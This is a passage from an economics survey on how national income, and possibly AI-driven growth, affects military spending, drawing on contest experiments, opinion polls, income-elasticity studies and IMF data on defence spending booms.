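*The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) reports a contest experiment with 357 students at the University of East Anglia in Britain. Groups of three competed for a prize of 180 tokens, each worth three pence. A player's chance of winning equalled their share of all the tokens bid. Players lost their bids whether or not they won, and kept any tokens they did not bid. Each group stayed together for 25 rounds, and each player's pay was the average of their earnings in five rounds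 drawn at random.

If players care only about expected earnings, the contest model predicts that each of *n* players will bid (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² for a prize of *V*. Here, that bid is 40 tokens. The formula does not include the budget, so the prediction is the same for anyone with more than 40 tokens to spend.

Some students received 90 tokens a round, others 180 and others 540. A fourth group received 180 a round plus a single payment of 360 tokens, which they could keep but not bid.

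| Treatment | Budget per round | Separate payment | Average bid | Bid as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | none | 46.4 | 52% |
| Medium | 180 | none | 69.5 | 39% |
| High | 540 | none | 45.9 | 8% |
| Wealth | 180 | 360 | 46.6 | 26% |

Bids rose by half when the budget doubled from 90 to 180 tokens, then fell by a third when it tripled to 540. Both changes were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001 for both), but bids at 90 and 540 tokens did not differ significantly. If bids stand for arms spending, the equivalent of the military burden is the share of the budget that players bid, which fell at both steps, even when bids rose.

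Part of the rise probably came from the low budget limiting what people could bid. In the medium treatment, 29 per cent of bids were above 90 tokens, more than players with the low budget could bid. A larger budget also leaves more room for error. Earlier contest experiments, which usually gave people no more than the value of the prize, had often found higher bids with higher budgets, and economists had attributed this to error. But error cannot explain why bids fell at 540 tokens, where players had the most room for it.

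Baik and colleagues attribute the fall to a wealth effect. On their account, players with small budgets bid more as they grow richer because they miss each token less, but at large budgets it matters more that the prize is worth less to them. They added the fourth treatment to test this. Its players had more money than those in the medium treatment but could make the same bids. They bid about as little as the players with 540 tokens.

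The evidence that extra money lowered bids is stronger than the evidence for why it did. Before the contest, the students chose among gambles that measured their attitude to risk, and those choices did not predict their bids. Diminishing marginal utility does not necessarily produce this pattern either. If players had logarithmic utility and treated each round separately, the model would predict that bids rise with the budget, to about 25, 32 and 37 tokens at the three levels. The separate payment was also worth only £10.80, which hardly changes what a student can afford. Perhaps players thought of the session's money separately from their other money, and cared less about winning once they had a reasonable amount of it.

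Baik and colleagues cite an analysis of 39 contest experiments that found a similar pattern, with bidding above the predicted level first rising and then falling as budgets grew relative to the prize.

The experiment resembles a dispute over an oil field more than a struggle for national survival. The prize stayed at 180 tokens while budgets grew sixfold, and the contest model also predicts that spending will stay about the same in that situation. A student who lost a round lost only the bid, usually worth a pound or two, and began the next round with a full budget. The students faced no threat of conquest, and in some contest models that threat leads richer states to arm more.

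Individual students are also poor stand-ins for governments, which act for groups. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, groups spent substantially more on conflict than individuals did, and both spent more than theory predicted. By the end of the experiment, the groups' material losses were 257 per cent of the predicted level. When members could see one another's contributions and punish each other, losses reached 869 per cent. Richardson's fatigue term treats domestic politics as a restraint on arming, but pressure inside a group can also increase spending.

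### Dividing resources between production and fighting

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects to test Hirshleifer's model, in which two sides produce a joint income and fight over it. Each member of a pair divided an endowment between production and fighting. According to Abbink's *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, the twelve treatments varied how unequal the endowments were, whether the decisiveness parameter was 1 or 4, and whether people kept the same partner.

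Subjects fought a little less than the model predicted, but far more than would have maximised their joint income. They fought harder when decisiveness was high. The paradox of power, in which the poorer side improves its relative position, generally appeared where the model predicted it and not elsewhere. In some cases the poorer player should have put everything into fighting, but usually held something back. Abbink points out that any mistake in those cases could only lower the amount put into fighting.

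Having fewer resources did not stop people from fighting in this experiment. The poorer players had less to lose by neglecting production, and relative effort mattered more than what each side could comfortably spare. But the experiment compares richer and poorer members of a pair, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when both sides grow rich together.

Players were more cooperative when they faced the same opponent repeatedly, even though nobody's budget changed. Durham and colleagues found more cooperation between fixed partners than between changing ones, and choices in the sixteenth round were further from the uncooperative prediction than choices overall. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repeated interaction considerably reduced fighting in a related game. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after substantial conflict at the start.

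Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, studied groups of ten in which each person chose to be a producer or a predator. Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. The model predicted that they would spend 77 per cent, a figure that depends only on how effective predators are and so would be the same in a richer economy. Producers often chose too little, which attracted more predators. In another treatment, one extra subject set the level of defence for all the producers. Some of these leaders tried to lower it so that people could produce more, but without much success. Their groups did best with heavy defence and no predation, which greatly reduced production but left everyone better off than before.

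The laboratory arms race in Abbink (2019) bears more directly on Drexler's abundance argument. Two players could buy weapons over repeated rounds, and the one with more could pay to launch a strike that almost wiped out the other's ability to earn. When the players could also trade to their mutual benefit, the risk of confrontation fell, but costly arms races did not necessarily become less likely. Trade gave both players more to lose from an attack and more to protect, which may be why they kept buying weapons. The same could be true of states that expect to grow rich together.

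### What voters say they would give up

Governments fund arms with money that people might prefer to spend on something else, so resistance from voters would limit how much governments can spend on arms. Surveys that mention no cost tend to find considerable support for higher military spending. The Guardian's *Europeans back higher defence spending amid Russia threat, poll finds* (2025) reports on a twelve-country poll for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Majorities in Poland and Denmark (70 per cent each) and Britain (57 per cent) favoured an increase, as did large minorities in Germany (47 per cent), Spain (46 per cent) and France (45 per cent).

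Support for defence spending looks much weaker when it has to compete with other uses of the money. Euronews' *Are EU citizens on board with higher defence spending* (2025) describes a poll in the European Union's regular Eurobarometer series in which defence came seventh out of ten areas for investment. Support was 12 per cent in Italy, 17 per cent in Spain and 50 per cent in Estonia, which borders Russia.

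*'Guns versus butter' in public opinion* (Sacchi, Buzzelli and de la Porte, 2025) reports the largest of these surveys to ask about a specific sacrifice. It asked 22,370 people in Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States whether they would accept cuts to pensions, social assistance or education to pay for the military. Opposition was widespread, strongest on the radical left and weaker towards the right. People in countries with a stronger military presence were more willing to accept cuts, but increases in national military spending were associated with greater opposition. If that pattern holds over time, voters will become more opposed to such cuts as a buildup continues.

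Sacchi and colleagues also cite a 2025 Danish poll on how to pay for a possible increase in defence spending, in which 36 per cent chose higher taxes, 31 per cent borrowing and only 20 per cent welfare cuts. In the think tank's poll, 70 per cent of Danes wanted more defence spending. Together, the two polls suggest that many supporters would object to welfare cuts, though not necessarily to other ways of paying for defence.

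None of these comparisons shows whether mentioning the cost lowers support, because the polls asked different people different questions. A proper test would randomly split one sample and tell only half of it who would pay. Even then, the other half might already have a cost in mind. In a survey by the bank ING in early 2026, over 60 per cent of respondents feared that spending on defence and infrastructure would mean higher taxes, although programmes such as Germany's rely on borrowing, and 38 per cent feared cuts elsewhere that could hurt them.

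In *French Citizens' Support for Financing Defense Spending*, Boyer, Foucault and Garson (2026) analysed how 1,313 French respondents wanted to finance a planned increase in the military budget. Respondents could choose more than one method, though most chose only one. Cuts to other state spending were the most popular, at 62 per cent, followed by debt (21.4 per cent), longer working time (18.3 per cent) and higher taxes (14.1 per cent). Those who favoured taxes most often wanted them to fall on wealth or company profits. The support for cuts seems to contradict the ten-country survey, but the French question did not say which spending would be cut. People may readily agree to cut "other spending" and then object when a government proposes to cut pensions.

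The French survey also links willingness to pay for defence to the perceived risk of armed conflict in the European Union. Respondents said whether they would accept lower defence spending in return for lower taxes or social contributions. Those who saw a fairly high risk of conflict were 23 percentage points more likely to refuse than those who saw a very low risk. The difference was only 13 points for those who saw a very high risk, perhaps because some of them thought more arms would make matters worse.

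Fear of war is of limited use for raising money. In the French survey, it was associated with greater support for taxes, but not for cuts to other spending. In the ten-country survey, concern about war mattered much less than political ideology. Boyer and colleagues also describe an experiment with Italians around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In peacetime, respondents preferred to reduce public debt by cutting the military before other budgets, but they became less willing to do so when the researchers presented the international situation as threatening.

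In France, income had no consistent relationship with willingness to keep defence spending at its existing level. If being richer were enough to make people care less about taxes, the better-off should have been more willing to turn down a tax cut. But this is weak evidence about economic growth. Rich people in France usually pay more tax than poor people, so a tax cut may be worth more to them. Growth that made everyone richer would also let the state spend more without raising tax rates.

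Most of these questions concern the loss of a pension, a public service or part of people's pay. Rapid growth could let a government arm without any such loss, and voters who would fight a cut might not notice an improvement they never received. But they might have their own plans for the extra money. Boyer and colleagues report on an experiment in which 3,533 British people compared packages of taxes and public spending. Respondents wanted defence spending to rise by about 3 per cent and housing spending by 19 per cent. The results appeared in January 2022, before the invasion of Ukraine, so opinion may have shifted since. Still, they suggest that voters would not automatically let the military have a constant share of a growing budget.

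Boyer and colleagues describe another study, which drew on 59 surveys from 27 countries between 1985 and 2008. It found that people who saw the state as an important creator of jobs could regard military and social spending as complements rather than alternatives. Automated arms factories would employ few people, so this source of support for military spending might shrink just as weapons became easier to produce.

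People give up nothing by answering a survey, and governments do not have to follow the answers. French respondents strongly preferred spending cuts to debt, yet Boyer and colleagues note that governments have often borrowed to avoid choosing between the military and social programmes. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and may forgive a tax rise they opposed. All ten countries in the survey by Sacchi and colleagues are democracies, so the results are a poor guide to how far public opinion restrains China or Russia, whose leaders do not face competitive elections.

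## How national income affects military spending across countries

Government budgets record what countries have spent on their armed forces, rather than what people say in surveys they would give up for stronger ones. Economists use these budgets to estimate the income elasticity of military spending. Most of the estimates below lie between about 0.5 and 1.5, so countries tend to spend more on their armed forces as they grow richer, but there is only weak evidence that they spend a larger share of their income.

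### Estimating the demand for military spending

Economists usually start with a government that values both security and civilian goods. Yesilyurt and Elhorst, in *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures*, set out the standard derivation. The government maximises a welfare function *U*(*S*, *C*), where *S* is security and *C* is civilian output, subject to the budget constraint

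*Y* = *p*_C · *C* + *p*_M · *M*

Here *Y* is national income, *M* is military spending in real terms, and *p*_C and *p*_M are the prices of civilian and military goods. Security depends on the country's own military spending, other countries' military spending, and circumstances such as wars and changes of regime. Solving the problem gives a demand equation in which military spending depends on income, other countries' spending, and those circumstances.

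Researchers usually estimate this equation in logarithms, so the coefficient on income is an elasticity. Many model the military burden, *M*/*Y*, instead of *M*. Because ln(*M*/*Y*) equals ln *M* − ln *Y*, the elasticity of military spending is then one plus the coefficient. A coefficient of zero means the burden stays constant as income grows. With a coefficient of −0.05, the elasticity is 0.95, and a country whose income doubles raises its military spending by 93 per cent while its burden falls from, say, 3 to 2.9 per cent.

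Comparing countries can give a very different estimate of how income affects military spending than following one country over time. Suppose country A has an income of 100 and spends 2 on its military, while country B has an income of 200 and spends 8. B has twice the income and four times the military spending, which suggests an elasticity of 2. But B may spend more because it has a hostile neighbour. If each country raises its military spending by 5 per cent when its income rises by 10 per cent, the elasticity over time is about 0.5. A "between" estimate, which compares countries' averages, would give 2, while a "within" or fixed-effects estimate, which uses only each country's departures from its own average, would give about 0.5.

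The within-country estimate is more relevant to AI-driven growth, which would make states richer without moving them to safer or more dangerous regions. But it may understate the effect of income because military budgets change slowly. Yesilyurt and Elhorst cite earlier research in which the coefficient on the previous year's burden ranged from about 0.7 to nearly one. At 0.8, only a fifth of the eventual effect of a change in income appears in the first year, so an equation that doesn't account for this delay may underestimate the full effect.

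### Income elasticities in three samples

Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, followed 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. Using changes within each country over time, they estimated the elasticity of military spending with respect to national income at 0.95. They also compared the averages of 103 countries, leaving out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and found an elasticity of about 0.99. When they allowed for inertia in spending in this smaller sample, the long-run elasticity was 1.11. The estimates below 1 imply that military spending falls as a share of income as countries grow richer, and the estimate above 1 implies that it rises, but none implies a large change.

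The equation includes population as well as GDP, so these elasticities describe growth in income per head. On the within estimate, a country with twice the population and the same GDP would have a burden about 27 per cent lower. Dunne and colleagues suggest that extra people may create civilian needs faster than security needs. Machine workers would add to income without needing schools or pensions, so their effect on military spending should resemble that of higher income per head.

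Douch and Solomon (2016), in *A dynamic panel analysis using SIPRI's extended military expenditure data*, studied 11 "middle powers", including Australia, Canada, Italy and Sweden, from 1961 to 2014 and found long-run income elasticities of military spending well above one. In their view, this shows that military power is partly a status good, which countries buy for standing as well as safety. Douch and Solomon (2019), in *Status or Security*, drew the same conclusion about 18 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1970 to 2014.

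| Study and method | Countries | Income elasticity | Elasticity with respect to threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunne and colleagues, within | 136 | 0.95 | Rivals' spending: 0.01, not significant |
| Dunne and colleagues, within | 103 | 0.95 | Spending of all states that affect its security: 0.12 |
| Dunne and colleagues, between | 103 | 0.99 | Spending of all states that affect its security: 0.09 |
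| Douch and Solomon, middle powers, long run | 11 | 1.2 to 2.0 | Size of nuclear arsenals: 0.21 |
| Douch and Solomon, Middle East, within | 18 | 1.06 to 1.09 | Spending of nearby states: 0.05 to 0.22 |
| Douch and Solomon, Middle East, long run | 18 | 0.55 to 0.72, but 1.49 in one version | Spending of nearby states: 0.01 to 0.13 |

The elasticities above one depend on what the equations hold constant. Both studies by Douch and Solomon control for other government spending, so the income coefficient measures how military spending changes when a country's economy grows but its government spends nothing extra on health, education or other civilian programs. Governments usually do spend more on these programs as the economy grows, and in both samples higher civilian spending goes with lower military spending.

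If civilian spending grows at the same rate as GDP, the net elasticity is the sum of the two coefficients. For the middle powers, it is between 0.16 and 0.89, depending on which measure of threat the equation uses. For the Middle East, the within estimates give about 0.5. On this reading, the military burden in both samples falls as countries grow, because governments spend much of their extra income on civilian goods.

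The estimates also vary with the period and the method. The middle powers had a long-run elasticity of 0.6 during the Cold War and 1.51 afterwards. In their Middle East study, Douch and Solomon say the elasticity is consistently high across methods, but six of their seven long-run estimates are below one. They also tried a method that uses past values of the variables to reduce the risk of reverse causation, which gave elasticities from 0.88 to 1.56.

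The response of military spending to economic growth does not change consistently with a country's income. When Dunne and colleagues divided their sample into four groups by income per head, the elasticities were 0.57 in the poorest group, 0.60 in the next, 1.05 in the one above it and 0.02 in the richest, where military spending barely responded to growth. But the sample period included the end of the Cold War, when many rich countries cut their forces while their economies grew. The equation has a variable for the years 1988 to 1990 but does not account for the gradual cuts that followed, so the low elasticity in the richest group may reflect greater safety rather than income.

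### Growth, recessions and threats

In *What goes up, must come down?*, Cappella Zielinski, Fordham and Schilde (2017) used data for many countries since the Second World War and found that economic decline had a larger effect on military spending than growth did. If a lack of money were what held military spending down, growth should raise it about as much as a recession cuts it. A recession puts pressure on every large item in a government's budget, often including the armed forces, while growth makes a bigger military affordable but doesn't create any need for it.

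Suppose, for example, that the income elasticity of military spending is 0.5 when income rises and 1 when it falls. If a country's income grows by 10 per cent and then returns to its original level, its military spending rises by 5 per cent and then falls by 9 per cent, ending almost 5 per cent below where it started. An economist who assumed a single elasticity would get a figure between 0.5 and 1, which would exaggerate how much military spending rises in a long boom.

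Cappella Zielinski and colleagues find a long-run relationship between the size of an economy and its military budget, but a recession can push spending away from it for years. Their result fits the view that states stop arming when they have roughly what they think they need. The result is not conclusive, because a ministry can cancel an order faster than it can plan a new weapon. Even so, if governments wanted many weapons they could not afford, they would probably spend more of the proceeds of growth on them.

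Cappella Zielinski and colleagues found no evidence that threats were related to short-run changes in military spending, and little evidence of a long-run relationship. Threats helped to explain why some states spend more than others, but not why a given state spends more at one time than at another. One might expect threats to have the opposite asymmetry from income, raising spending more as they grow than they lower it as they recede, because officers and defence officials ask for more money in danger and have an interest in understating the possible savings afterwards.

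In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) found that the threat of conflict strongly affected military spending in 165 countries from 1950 to 2000. They estimated each country's probability of becoming involved in a fatal military dispute from features of its relations with other states, such as distance, trade and whether both were democracies. Using predicted risk reduces the problem that a state's own arms buildup may provoke disputes. A rise of one percentage point in this probability was associated with about 3 per cent more military spending. With an income elasticity of one, 3 per cent economic growth would produce the same increase.

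These two findings are compatible if much of the effect that Nordhaus and colleagues found comes from lasting differences between safe and dangerous regions. Israel and Ireland face different risks year after year, and an estimate based on changes within each country doesn't capture that difference. The weak effect of threats over time also has exceptions, such as Europe's rearmament after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which began during a period of slow growth.

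Evidence that states react directly to each other's military spending, as in Richardson's model, is harder to find. Dunne and colleagues listed the states that affect each country's security, mostly neighbours and regional powers, and then the hostile ones among them. They found that a country raises its military spending by about 1.2 per cent if all the listed states raise theirs by 10 per cent. Spending by the hostile states had no clear additional effect. When they let the response to rivals differ between 35 countries, it was significantly positive in eight and significantly negative in five. Pakistan was one of the five, although India and Pakistan are among the few pairs for which other researchers have repeatedly found an arms race.

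They suggest that neighbours may copy one another's equipment or respond to a common danger, such as a nearby war. An earlier study using different military spending data found a strong response to rivals, so the result also depends on the dataset. Yesilyurt and Elhorst compared 32 combinations of statistical model and definition of a neighbour, using data for 144 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found that a country's military burden depended mainly on other countries' burdens. The best-fitting definition counted countries as neighbours if they shared a land or sea border, and treated the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as neighbours of every country.

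### Oil and aid as unearned income

Military spending and income can affect each other, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of income. A war may shrink the economy while raising military spending, and a heavy military burden may slow growth by crowding out investment. Windfalls help isolate the effect of income when they reach a country for reasons unrelated to its military plans. They also resemble automated output more closely than ordinary growth does, because they provide income that requires little labour from the population.

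Oil exporters are among the world's heaviest military spenders relative to their income. In 2016, Oman spent 16.7 per cent of its national income on its military, and Saudi Arabia spent 10.4 per cent. But the Gulf is a dangerous region, and a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of oil from that of insecurity. Oil revenue also depends partly on a government's own choices. Brausmann and Grieg point out that a leader may avoid developing other industries in order to keep control of the country's main source of income, and that instability in producing countries can change the oil price. They prefer to study oil discoveries instead, because leaders can hardly predict them.

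Cotet and Tsui (2010), in *Oil and Conflict*, looked at years in which a country had drilled at least one exploratory well, because how much oil a country finds once it is searching is largely a matter of luck. Discoveries raised military spending in nondemocratic countries and did not make violent challenges to the state more likely. They found similar results in a larger sample that included countries without exploration, after matching countries by how likely they were to explore. Some selection bias may remain, since governments decide how hard to search and autocracies appear to drill more than democracies.

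Cotet and Tsui suggest that oil-rich autocracies spend effectively to deter potential challengers. This is the clearest evidence that unearned income can cause a military buildup, but the buildup may have been aimed at domestic opponents. The effect also seems to depend on who controls the money, since a ruler who receives oil revenue directly does not have to persuade taxpayers to give anything up.

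Changes in the oil price provide a second, weaker test. *The Effect of Crude Oil Price Changes on Civil Conflict Intensity* covers 67 states that experienced conflict between 1989 and 2019, and finds that low average oil prices were associated with lower military spending. Douch and Solomon cite SIPRI's observation that military spending in the Middle East fell sharply after the oil price dropped in 2014, while exporting countries prioritised social programmes. Most producers have little influence over the world price, so reverse causation is less of a problem than with GDP, although a war in a major exporter can raise the price.

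Over the whole period they studied, Douch and Solomon found no sign that income from natural resources raised military spending in the region. Their within estimates show a negative effect, and most of their other estimates show none. But the equation already includes GDP, which counts oil income, so the result means that a dollar from oil adds no more to the military budget than a dollar from elsewhere. Finding oil could still raise the budget by raising GDP.

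Foreign aid is also unearned income. Donors usually intend it for civilian purposes, but a government can use it to pay for a school it would have built anyway and spend the money it saves on arms. In *Unintended Consequences* (2007), Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler's best estimate was that about 11 per cent of aid ends up in military spending. A simple correlation between the two could mislead, because donors may favour military allies or penalise countries that spend heavily on arms. Collier and Hoeffler tried to avoid this problem by using variables that help explain how much aid a country receives but should not affect its military budget directly.

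In a country that spends 2 or 3 per cent of GDP on its military, an extra dollar of ordinary income adds only two or three cents to military spending. A dollar of aid adds more because much of it goes to the government, whereas most ordinary income goes to households and firms. The effect of automated output on military spending may therefore depend on who owns the machines. Output from state-owned machines could fund the military much as oil revenue does, but the government would have to tax the output of privately owned ones, which voters and owners can resist.

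Windfalls are a poor guide to automation for two other reasons. First, an oil exporter usually buys its weapons abroad, so its new wealth does not expand the world's capacity to make them, whereas automated factories could produce weapons and make them cheaper. Second, oil tends to enrich one country at a time, while several rivals might automate together. In the contest model, growth shared by rivals can lead to much more arming.

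### The falling world burden and the decline of armies

Military spending has fallen as a share of world output as the world has grown richer. On SIPRI's figures, it was about 6 per cent of world GDP in the early 1960s and 2.5 per cent in 2024. World output grew roughly eightfold between those dates, so real military spending a little more than tripled. If only income had changed, this would imply an income elasticity of military spending of about 0.6. But the Cold War also ended during this period, and the share has risen again in recent years as wars and rivalries have worsened. The long fall shows that growth does not automatically raise the share of output spent on the military, but it does not show how much growth contributed to the fall.

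In a group of European countries with records going back a thousand years, the share of the population in the armed forces rose for about nine centuries, peaked in the early twentieth century and then fell. Figures for up to 146 countries since 1816 show the same rise and fall as incomes grow. The pattern is less clear for the share of income that countries spend on their militaries. That share tends to rise with income, and there are signs of a later decline only in years when a country was at war.

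An economic model explains the rise and decline of armies by the cost of soldiers relative to equipment. In the model, two countries divide their people between soldiers and workers, and the workers produce food, military equipment and other goods. A poor country needs most of its workers on farms. As farming becomes more productive, the country can spare more people for both the army and the arms industry. Further growth makes soldiers expensive, because each one could have produced more as a worker, while equipment becomes cheaper to make.

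Let *Z* be the productivity of a worker and ε (epsilon) the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily equipment can replace soldiers. Each country chooses its forces so that

equipment per soldier = *k* · *Z*^ε

where *k* is a constant. If ε is greater than one, equipment per soldier grows faster than productivity, and the share of people in the army eventually approaches zero. The historical figures imply an ε of between 1.15 and 1.24. At 1.2, a country that doubles its productivity and keeps spending the same share of income on equipment would reduce the share of its people in the army by about 13 per cent.

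Even a thousandfold rise in productivity would only reduce the share of people in the army to between a fifth and a third of its original level. But this estimate is based on equipment that needed crews. Weapons that operate themselves would make ε much larger, and a country could then do without soldiers after far less growth.

In this model, a smaller army does not necessarily mean a smaller military burden. As productivity grows, the share of income spent on equipment settles at half the fraction of output that the two countries can take from each other, as in the simplest version of Hirshleifer's model. Growth therefore stops raising the burden once farming is a small part of the economy. A country that is richer than its opponent also chooses a lower burden. In the historical data, after adjusting for income per head, the share of income a country spends on its military is about 7 to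 9 per cent lower when its GDP is twice its opponents' than when it is equal to theirs.

If the countries face each other repeatedly, fast growth can reduce arming further. Each has more future consumption to lose if cheating brings retaliation, and with enough growth or patience they can avoid war entirely. This is the opposite of Grossman and Mendoza's paradox of anticipated abundance. It depends on the cheated country being able to retaliate, which an overwhelming first strike might prevent.

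### Growth of tens of per cent a year

Differences between elasticities hardly matter in an ordinary decade, but they would matter a great deal if AI produced very fast growth. The figures below assume that the military burden starts at 3 per cent and that spending adjusts to income immediately.

| Income elasticity | Spending after 10 years of 3% growth | Spending after 10 years of 30% growth | Burden after 10 years of 30% growth |
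|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.2 times | 4.2 times | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.3 times | 12 times | 2.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 51 times | 11% |

Ten years of 30 per cent growth would raise income nearly fourteenfold, about as much as 89 years of growth at 3 per cent. None of the samples used to estimate the elasticities above covers more than about half a century. A few small oil producers have briefly grown this fast, including Guyana, whose economy grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022, but their experience is weak evidence about countries that make their own weapons.

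The estimates also hold other countries' spending constant, which would be unrealistic if a whole region grew at once. Each country would then respond to both its own income and its neighbours' larger budgets. Dunne and colleagues found an income elasticity of 0.95 and a response of 0.12 to other states' spending, which give a combined elasticity of 0.95/(1 − 0.12), or about 1.08. At that elasticity, the burden would rise from 3 to 3.7 per cent over the fast decade instead of falling to 2.6. A stronger reaction to neighbours would raise the burden further.

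Slow budget adjustment would have the opposite effect. In Douch and Solomon's study of middle powers, a 1 per cent rise in income raises military spending by only about 0.4 per cent in the same year, and governments then close between 3 and 11 per cent of the remaining gap between actual spending and its long-run level each year. Suppose the long-run elasticity is 1 and governments close 9 per cent of the gap each year. At 3 per cent growth, military spending's share of income settles at 82 per cent of the level it would reach if income stopped growing. At 30 per cent growth, it settles at 17 per cent of that level, because the budget lags further behind the economy. Military spending would still grow by 30 per cent a year once its share of income had settled.

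Governments might not keep to habits formed when growth was slow. A finance ministry whose revenue grew by a third every year could revise the military budget more often, and would have good reason to if a rival did so first. The studies also contain almost no evidence about cheaper weapons. The demand equation includes a price for military goods, but Douch and Solomon left that price out of their Middle East study for lack of data, in effect assuming that military and civilian prices move together.

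## What governments give up during military buildups

Estimates of income elasticity measure how military budgets change with national income, but not what governments give up to pay for weapons. Economists study that by looking at large, fast buildups and checking whether debt or taxes rose afterwards, or public services or household consumption fell. If the budget constraint on arming is real, at least one of these should have happened.

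The broadest study of this kind is a chapter of the *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) half-yearly report on the world economy. *Defense Spending* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026) describes the chapter's methods and its data, which cover up to 164 economies from 1946 to 2024.

### How the IMF identifies and compares booms

A defence spending boom begins when the two-year average of a country's military burden rises by at least one percentage point, and it lasts until the burden falls. There have been 215 such booms since 1946, 189 of them in emerging and developing economies. In 99 of the 215, there was fighting on the country's own territory in the year before the boom or within three years of its start. The IMF economists call the other 116 peacetime booms, even if the country was fighting abroad. These include the American buildup of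 1965, during the Vietnam War.

To estimate what follows a boom, they use a method called local projections, which means running a separate regression for each number of years after the boom begins. For an outcome *Y*, such as public debt as a share of GDP, and a horizon of *h* years, the equation is

*Y*(*t* + *h*) − *Y*(*t* − 1) = α + β · *Boom*(*t*) + controls

*Boom* equals 1 in the year a boom starts and 0 otherwise. The controls account for each country's usual trend, events that affected all countries in a given year, and recent booms. If debt rises by 10 points of GDP after booms and by 3 points over the same number of years in otherwise similar cases without a boom, β is 7.

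Governments do not start buildups at random. A war can prompt a buildup and also wreck the economy, and the estimates would then wrongly include the war's damage as an effect of the buildup. The economists therefore use only peacetime buildups to estimate the effect on output, and they leave out fragile states and developing countries that depend on commodity exports.

After excluding those two groups of countries, Balima and colleagues found that armed conflict helped predict when a boom would start, but economic growth, government revenue and recessions did not. Ordinary military spending in the full sample, however, tended to rise after government revenue rose. Rising revenue seems to increase military budgets gradually, while armed conflict seems to trigger the large increases.

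### Debt, taxes and social spending

A typical military buildup raises spending by 2.7 per cent of GDP over about two and a half years, and governments borrow roughly two-thirds of the money. In the first year, larger deficits cover 1.1 points of GDP and extra revenue only 0.2. Revenue contributes more later, reaching a total of about 1.2 points by the third year. Cuts to other programmes also tend to come late, perhaps because governments turn to them once borrowing gets expensive.

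Within three years of the start of a buildup, the annual deficit is about 2.6 points of GDP larger and public debt about 7 points higher than without one. After wartime buildups, debt is about 14 points higher. At 4 per cent interest, an extra 7 points of debt costs a government about 0.3 per cent of GDP a year. Most countries can bear that, but they must also fund the larger military budget for as long as they want the larger forces.

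Much of the average increase in debt comes from wars. After peacetime booms, debt did not rise as a share of GDP on average, and social spending did not fall. When Balima and colleagues instead defined booms by how fast the military burden grows, debt showed no average rise, because wartime increases and peacetime decreases cancelled out. Part of the wartime increase also comes from lost output rather than spending on weapons. In a separate analysis, Balima and colleagues found that countries where fighting takes place lose about 7 per cent of their output within five years. If a country's debt is 60 per cent of GDP and its economy shrinks by 7 per cent, the debt ratio rises to 64.5 per cent even if the government borrows nothing.

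The headline figure of 7 points therefore overstates how much arming adds to public debt in a country at peace, but someone still has to pay for the buildup. Borrowing was the largest source of money in 39 per cent of all booms, higher revenue in 35 per cent, and cuts to other spending in 26 per cent.

Where governments financed military booms mainly through cuts, non-military spending excluding debt interest fell by more than 20 per cent in real terms within three years, or about 2 per cent of GDP. Social spending, including social protection, health and education, accounted for about half of this. In advanced economies, social spending fell by about 7 per cent in real terms. These results show how much a government takes from civilian programmes when it does not borrow or tax enough. They cannot show how often arming leads to cuts, because the economists chose these booms because they were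 financed mainly by cuts.

What a government gives up during a buildup depends largely on politics. In *Guns, Butter, and Growth*, Ondercin and Palmer used American data from 1947 to 2007 to study military spending, social spending, taxes, debt and growth together. They found that whether military spending displaced social spending depended on how much leaders cared about protecting the welfare state relative to other goals, such as avoiding debt. Two governments could therefore carry out the same buildup and give up different things.

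How governments pay for a buildup also depends on how long it lasts. In 103 of the 215 booms, the military burden returned to its old level within ten years, and governments typically borrowed the full cost of the buildup for the first three years. In the other 112, the burden stayed up, and higher revenue covered about half of the cost over those first three years. A government can borrow to buy a stock of missiles and repay the loan later, but it needs a permanent source of money to maintain a larger army.

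### Why households may not notice at first

Three years after the start of a peacetime military boom, private consumption was about 3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, which seems to contradict the guns-versus-butter trade-off. Real GDP was also more than 3 per cent higher, and private investment had grown. Consumer prices rose by almost 3.6 per cent more than usual, though this effect faded.

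How much civilians give up depends on the multiplier, the increase in output for each extra dollar of military spending. If the multiplier is 1, output rises by as much as military spending, and civilians have as much left as before. If it is 0.6, they have 40 cents less for each extra dollar the military spends. If it is above 1, they have more. Military spending can raise output in this way when workers or factories are idle.

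The apparent gain in consumption probably overstates the benefit of military spending, since it comes with an estimated multiplier above 1. Balima and colleagues tried to estimate the causal effect more reliably by isolating booms that governments began for reasons unrelated to their own economies. They had GPT-5, a language model, identify the main motive for each of 116 peacetime booms, then checked its answers by hand. Foreign threats or alliance commitments were the main motive for 59 booms that showed no sign of domestic unrest, recession or a commodity windfall. The multiplier estimated from these 59 booms is about 1, with wide margins of error.

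The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, gives a slightly lower usual range of 0.6 to 1 in *The fiscal and economic impacts of higher defence spending* (2026). The economist Ethan Ilzetzki uses similar figures in *Guns and Growth* (2025), a report for the Kiel Institute, a German research centre. He estimates that if Europe raised military spending from 2 to 3.5 per cent of GDP, its output would grow by 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. Civilians would then lose at most 0.6 per cent of GDP, and possibly nothing. He concludes that the short-run trade-off with private consumption is limited, and advises governments to borrow at first.

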